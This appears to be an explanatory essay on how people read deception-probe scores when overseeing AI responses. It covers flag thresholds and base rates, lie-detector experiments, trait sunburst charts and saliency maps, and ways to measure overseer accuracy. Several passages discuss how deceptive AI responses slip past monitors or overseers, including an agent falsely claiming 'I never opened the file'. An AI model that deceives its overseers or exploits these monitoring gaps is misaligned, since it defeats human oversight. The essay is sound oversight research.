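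| Share of innocent responses that score this high | False alarms | True alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 899 | 14 | 1.5% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 90 | 21 | 19% |
| less than 0.01% | 10 | 60 | 86% |

A plain flag doesn't show these differences, and an overseer who has read 50 false alarms from the first level may hurry through a flag from the third. With three levels, the overseer could start with the 70 flags that contain most of the deception. Real innocent scores may include more extreme values than a bell curve would, and the top level would then contain more false alarms.

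### Showing how often past flags were right

A display could use past reviews to estimate the figure in the last column of that table and print it beside each flag. Schuler tested the idea twice with students who tracked a target while searching drone images for threats. The students could follow an automatic aid or check the images themselves.

The first test was a reanalysis of data from 60 students in three groups. One group knew how often the aid's alarms and silences were each right. The second knew only how often the aid was right overall, and the third knew how often it sounded an alarm when there was a threat and how often it stayed silent when there was none. The table shows the second half of the session with the less reliable aid, whose alarms were right 54% of the time and whose silences 92%.

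| What students knew | Silences trusted without checking | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| How often alarms and silences were right | 85% | 278 |
| How often the aid was right overall | 49% | 265 |
| Hit rate and correct-silence rate | 36% | 256 |

The students in the first group did best, but mainly because they stopped checking when no alarm sounded. The information had no significant effect on how often they followed alarms. Skipping those checks is a poor strategy for catching deception, because the display could truthfully report that more than 99.99% of unflagged responses are honest even if the probe had missed five lies.

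In the second test, 78 students used an aid whose alarms were right 67% of the time. Some saw the shares as percentages, some as counts, and some not at all. Total scores didn't differ significantly between the groups. Students who saw counts ignored about 6% of alarms without checking, and those who weren't shown the shares ignored about 2%. All the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so those who weren't shown the shares could work them out. Overseers seldom get such feedback, so they may need the shares more, but no experiment seems to have tested this.

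Counts are probably still a better format than probabilities. Schuler cites a 1998 study in which 48 doctors had to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to be ill. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given counts. A label such as "9 of the last 100 flags at this level were right" also saves overseers the calculation. It is much less likely to mislead than "this probe catches 95% of deception", which many people would take to mean that 95% of flags are right.

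To supply the count, someone has to establish which past responses were deceptive. If the verdicts come from overseers who already dismiss most flags, the label will understate how often the probe is right, and the next overseers will dismiss even more. Small samples also make the count unreliable. If 9 of 100 flags were right, the true share could easily be anywhere from 5 to 16%. At the lowest level in the illustration, there's about a one in five chance that 100 flags would contain no deception at all. A label reading "0 of 100" could lead overseers to stop checking that level, even though it contains 14 deceptive responses.

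### How many false alarms is one catch worth?

The illustration gives a price for each step down in score:

| Step | False alarms per extra deceptive response |
|---|---|
| Adding the middle level to the top one | 4 |
| Adding the lowest level | 64 |
| Letting overseers act on amber | 666 |

If a miss is again 100 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the lowest level is worth reviewing but the amber band isn't. If a miss could mean a stolen model or a sabotaged safety test, 666 reviews might be worth doing. But a company should make that choice openly when it sets the threshold, rather than leave it to whoever picked the colors.

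These figures assume that overseers recognize every deceptive response they open. If they instead overlook 40% of them, as people can in searches for rare targets, they would catch 57 of the 95 deceptive responses above the threshold. With the amber band, they would open 98 deceptive responses, but if the extra 1,998 false alarms raise the share they overlook to 42%, they would still catch about 57.

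## Do overseers judge better when they see detector scores?

People tend to spot lies better with a good detector's score than without one, but not as well as the detector would alone. Some accept the score when it is wrong, and others reject it when it is right. No experiment seems to have measured these errors with deception probes, so the evidence comes from studies of people judging whether others were lying, charts of a chatbot's traits, and AI explanations drawn over images.

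### Hedging and leaning toward belief

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people written accounts of operations, car accidents and missed work deadlines, half of which contained lies. Each account came with a score from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), supposedly from an AI lie detector. The researchers made up the scores so that 89% pointed the right way for one group and 54% for the other, and they told each group how accurate its detector was. People then judged each account themselves on a slider with the same scale.

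People's answers were further from the 89% detector's score when the score was more confident, especially when it indicated a lie. The researchers had expected the gap to shrink. The average answers in the table are estimates, calculated by adding the average gap to the midpoint of each score range.

| Score indicating a lie | Average answer | Score indicating truth | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
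| −5 | +3 | +5 | +13 |
| −15 | −3 | +15 | +19 |
| −25 | −10 | +25 | +21 |
| −35 | −9 | +35 | +26 |
| −45 | −19 | +45 | +30 |

For accusations, the gap between people's answers and the detector's scores grew from 8 points to 26 as the scores became more confident. Loconte and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to confident predictions, but the effect seems milder. People generally became more suspicious as the accusations became more confident, but their suspicion rose less than the detector's scores. The gap would also grow for someone who ignored the detector and left every answer at zero.

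The slider may have encouraged this, because its handle started at zero and people had to drag it to give any other answer. But the starting position can't explain why people discounted accusations more than reassurances, since zero is equally far from both ends. In each row, the midpoint between the two average answers is 5 to 9 points on the "true" side of zero, so people seem to have leaned slightly toward belief as well as hedged.

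If everyone had done this to the same degree, the scores would have stayed in the same order and people's AUROC would have matched the detector's 0.90. People's AUROC was 0.76, so they must also have changed the order, rating some lies as more truthful than some true accounts. The slider could explain part of the drop if it affected some people more than others. Researchers could test this by starting the handle at a random point or hiding it until people click on the scale.

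With the 54% detector, people had an AUROC of 0.57, not significantly better than the detector's 0.54. The study had no group without a detector, so it didn't measure how much the better detector helped. Unaided people usually do little better than chance at spotting lies, so the AUROC of 0.76 that people reached with the better detector was probably a large improvement, even though it was worse than the detector alone.

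### Choosing to see the verdict

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, did include people without a detector. They asked 2,040 people to judge one statement each about someone's weekend plans. The judges knew that half of all the statements were lies. They earned a bonus for a correct answer, and the writer was sure of a bonus only if the judge made no accusation. The detector was a real language model that the researchers had trained on such statements, and it gave a plain verdict of true or false.

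| Condition | Correct judgments | Statements called lies |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 46% | 19% |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 56% | 30% |
| Judges could buy the verdict | 51% | 32% |
| Detector alone | 67% | 64% |

Judges who were automatically shown the verdict improved about half as much as they would have by always following it. They followed 87% of "true" verdicts but only 40% of "lie" verdicts.

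When the detector's verdict cost £0.05, about a third of judges bought it, and 85% of the buyers who saw a "lie" verdict made the accusation. This looks like over-trust, since only 63% of the detector's accusations were right. That 63% would be far lower if lies were rare.

The judges who bought the verdict don't seem to have been more suspicious to begin with. In a fourth group, judges could ask for the verdict but never received it. Those who asked made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't, but the difference was not significant.

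The 40% figure may therefore combine people who usually follow the verdict with people who ignore it. Suppose a third of the people who saw the verdict automatically would have bought it, and followed "lie" verdicts 85% of the time. The other two thirds must then have made accusations after about 20% of "lie" verdicts, which is roughly the accusation rate with no detector. This assumes that paying for a verdict doesn't itself make people more willing to follow it, which it might.

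A company that measured only average reliance could make the same mistake with a probe. Its staff might appear to rely on the score moderately when some almost always follow it and others never use it.

### Would people hesitate to accuse an AI?

Loconte and colleagues offer several explanations for the reluctance to accuse. According to truth-default theory, people assume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, and a score without reasons may not be enough to do so. False accusations also harm both the accused and the accuser socially. People may also overrate their own ability to spot lies.

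There is some evidence that people moved away from the detector's scores because they overrated their own skill. Those who thought they were better than the detector moved further from its scores, with a rank correlation of 0.34. But they gave this opinion after the task, so disagreeing with the detector may have caused it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites a separate finding that people who overestimate their own skill rely on AI too little.

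The evidence is mixed on whether social consequences make people reluctant to accuse others of lying. Judges in the weekend-plans experiment, whose decisions could cost the writer money, accused far fewer people than the number they knew were lying. However, how guilty they expected to feel about a wrong accusation didn't predict whether they bought the detector's verdict. Loconte and colleagues told their participants nothing about consequences for the writers, and the participants still tended to believe the statements.

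Nobody seems to have tested whether this reluctance extends to accusing an AI. The social consequences should be smaller, since a chatbot has no bonus to lose. But a false accusation can still hurt people, for example if a blocked response interrupts a customer's work or a report of deception delays a colleague's project. Overseers could also default to believing an AI, as people do with each other, because most of the responses they read will be honest. But an overseer whose job is to look for deception may start out suspicious, and then over-trust would be the larger risk.

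Overrated skill seems the most likely of the three to carry over. An overseer can easily form a confident opinion from a fluent, polite response, even when the text contains no sign of what the model is doing.

### From a dashboard to a sunburst

In an early test of how people react to probe scores, Chen and colleagues built a dashboard in 2024 that displayed a chatbot's estimates about its user. The estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. Ten of the 19 participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the estimates were right. Participants could check them because they knew their own age and gender, but an overseer usually has no such way to check a deception score.

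A guess could be wrong about the user but still explain the chatbot's behavior. One man received suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as female. Participants could also change a guess and see how the answer changed. When the same man set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened his Maldives trip from ten days to eight. This was evidence that the displayed trait affected the answer, which a score alone can't provide.

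The sunburst chart that Karny and colleagues introduced in 2025 shows the chatbot's own traits. Its inner ring has a green section for desirable traits, a red one for harmful traits and a gray one for the rest. Outside the ring, each trait has a wedge whose length is proportional to its score. The researchers preferred this to a bar chart because people pay more attention to the top of a list, and because the sunburst's outline gives an impression of the whole personality at a glance.

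A wedge gets wider as it gets longer, so its area grows faster than the score. If the inner ring has a radius of 1 and a full score adds a length of 1, the area for a score *s* is proportional to (1 + *s*)² − 1. A score of 0.2 gives 0.44 and a score of 0.8 gives 2.24, so a score four times as high gets about five times the area. With an inner radius of 0.5, it gets six times the area.

People who judge wedges by area will exaggerate the strongest traits. Judging by length avoids this, but lengths are harder to compare on wedges than on bars because wedges point in different directions. The colors can also mislead, since toxicity is in the red section even when its score is low. Bars with a shared baseline would probably be easier to read, though nobody seems to have compared wedges and bars for these scores.

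### Trust without better decisions

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to write the system prompt for an emotional support chatbot. About half of them saw the sunburst before they talked to their chatbot.

| Measure | With sunburst | Without | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot (out of 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 | yes |
| Different prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 | no |
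| Messages sent to the chatbot | 8.19 | 9.13 | no |
| Satisfaction with its character (out of 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 | no |

The two groups' final chatbots also had similar trait scores, and both groups were about equally confident that they could predict unintended behavior. People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7.

The increase in trust is less certain than it looks, because the sunburst group already trusted the chatbot slightly more before seeing the chart, and the change in trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. Higher trust is also an improvement only if the chatbot is trustworthy.

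The task may have been too easy to show a benefit. People were designing supportive chatbots, and none of the prompts produced a positive toxicity score, so the chart had little danger to show. The researchers also asked people to predict their chatbot's traits before they saw the chart, but not afterward. People overestimated honesty and underestimated sycophancy, which suggests that they need help, but the study didn't test whether the chart corrected these errors.

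The team's 2026 follow-up tested this, and people who saw the chart gave ratings closer to the scores. However, Karny and colleagues measured error as the distance between a person's rating and the scores shown in the chart, which come from the chatbot's activations. A rating that matched a wrong score therefore still counted as accurate, and the improvement could mean only that people read and remembered the chart.

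This matters because the scores often disagreed with people's impressions of the chatbot. Without a chart, ten minutes of conversation moved people's ratings further from the scores. People may have misread the chatbot, or the scores may have measured something that didn't affect its replies, and this measure of error can't show which.

In the follow-up, one participant trusted a chart too much and another used one too little. The first used a static chart, calculated before the conversation began, to guide their ratings. They called the chatbot mildly sycophantic, although its scores had been on the honest side for most of the conversation. The second saw a chart that updated after every message but preferred to judge the replies "on my own". They gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, although its empathy score was negative on every turn.

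People who saw no chart became significantly more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot's behavior, while those who saw one did not. A display may therefore make people more aware of what they don't know, but a significant difference between the groups would be stronger evidence.

### Explanations that increase agreement

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's classification. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 studies of how well people perform with these maps. Of the 47 studies that also tested people without explanations, 55% found a benefit, 70% no effect and 30% worse performance with the maps. The figures add up to more than 100% because some studies reported different results for different conditions.

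Whether saliency maps helped depended largely on the task. They helped most reliably when people had to find out what the AI was doing wrong, such as relying on an image's background. They rarely helped people classify the image themselves. If text heatmaps work the same way, they should be more useful to a researcher checking whether a probe reacts to the word "lie" than to an overseer deciding whether an agent lied.

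Even AI experts can draw the wrong conclusion. In one study Müller reviewed, experts found an apparent problem in a few highlighted images and then stopped looking for other problems.

Like Villavicencio and colleagues' word heatmap, saliency maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. In a medical study, the maps led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy patients. Even poor maps could be persuasive, since distorted maps often led to about the same performance as normal ones.

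Only two of the reviewed studies compared different ways of drawing the same maps. In one, radiologists looked for broken bones using either an ordinary heatmap or a red and blue version whose colors indicated whether there was a fracture. The ordinary heatmap led to more accurate diagnoses, but only among less experienced radiologists. The other study compared heatmaps to blurring and found no difference. This limited evidence suggests that a better drawing can't compensate for an explanation that doesn't suit the task.

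### What a display can change

Telling people how accurate a detector is can change how much weight they give its scores. In the experiment by Loconte and colleagues, people answered about −19 on average when the 89% detector gave a score near −45, but only about −5 when the score came from the 54% detector. They were right to give the better detector more weight, though they still gave it too little.

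A display can also control when people see the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which a risk score didn't improve people's decisions about defendants awaiting trial, because they anchored on the number. The book's remedies include asking people for their own judgment before they see the score and requiring them to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with it.

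These remedies mainly target over-trust. Asking for a judgment first could make under-use worse, because someone who has already written "looks honest" may be even less willing to accept a correct flag. The queue would also have to include some responses that the probe did not flag, or overseers would know before judging that the probe had flagged every response.

A display can't supply evidence that the overseer doesn't have. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they supervised AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably.

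The same could happen with a probe. If an agent writes "I never opened the file" and the sentence gets a score of +2.4, a better color scheme won't show the overseer whether the agent opened the file. The overseer needs the log of the agent's actions to check that, so linking the flagged sentence to the log may help more than any change to the heatmap.

A display also cannot remove the pressures on the overseer. If customers complain when the overseer blocks an honest response, but passing a deceptive one has no visible consequence, the overseer has a good reason to discount every detector warning.

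### Measuring judgment instead of satisfaction

People can give the worse design higher satisfaction ratings, as the climate scientists did with the rainbow scale. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. These interfaces reduced over-reliance, but people rated them less favorably than ones that took less effort.

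The share of flags that overseers confirm isn't a good measure either. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that a record of approvals and rejections can't show whether the reviewer distinguished good outputs from bad ones. Suppose two overseers each review 100 flagged test responses, and the developer knows that 50 are deceptive and 50 are innocent.

| | Deceptive responses confirmed | Innocent responses confirmed | Flags confirmed |
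|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| Overseer B | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 80% |

Overseers A and B both confirm 80% of the flags. Overseer A does no better than chance. If missing a deceptive response is worse than making a false accusation, A would improve the results by accepting every flag, which would catch ten more deceptive responses but also make ten more false accusations. Overseer B clears 20 innocent responses without missing any deception, and so has the higher sensitivity in signal detection terms.

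A developer should therefore report over-trust and under-use separately. Over-trust is the share of wrong flags that an overseer confirms, 80% for A and 60% for B. Under-use is the share of correct flags that an overseer rejects, 20% for A and zero for B. The test should also include deceptive responses that the probe missed, to find out whether overseers can still catch them when the display shows a low score.

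A company could measure how much the display helps by comparing the accuracy of overseers without scores, the probe's flags alone, and overseers with scores on the same responses. If overseers do better with the scores than without them but worse than the flags alone, as in the lie-detection experiments, the display is helping but the final human decision reduces accuracy. The company might still want a person to make that decision, for example because someone has to be accountable for it, but it would know how much accuracy it was losing.

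*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes how well people think they are overseeing an agent, what they do to check it, and whether the checks work. A test of a probe display could measure all three by asking overseers how sure they are of each verdict, recording which passages and action logs they open, and comparing their verdicts with the truth. If they are right 60% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, they are overconfident.
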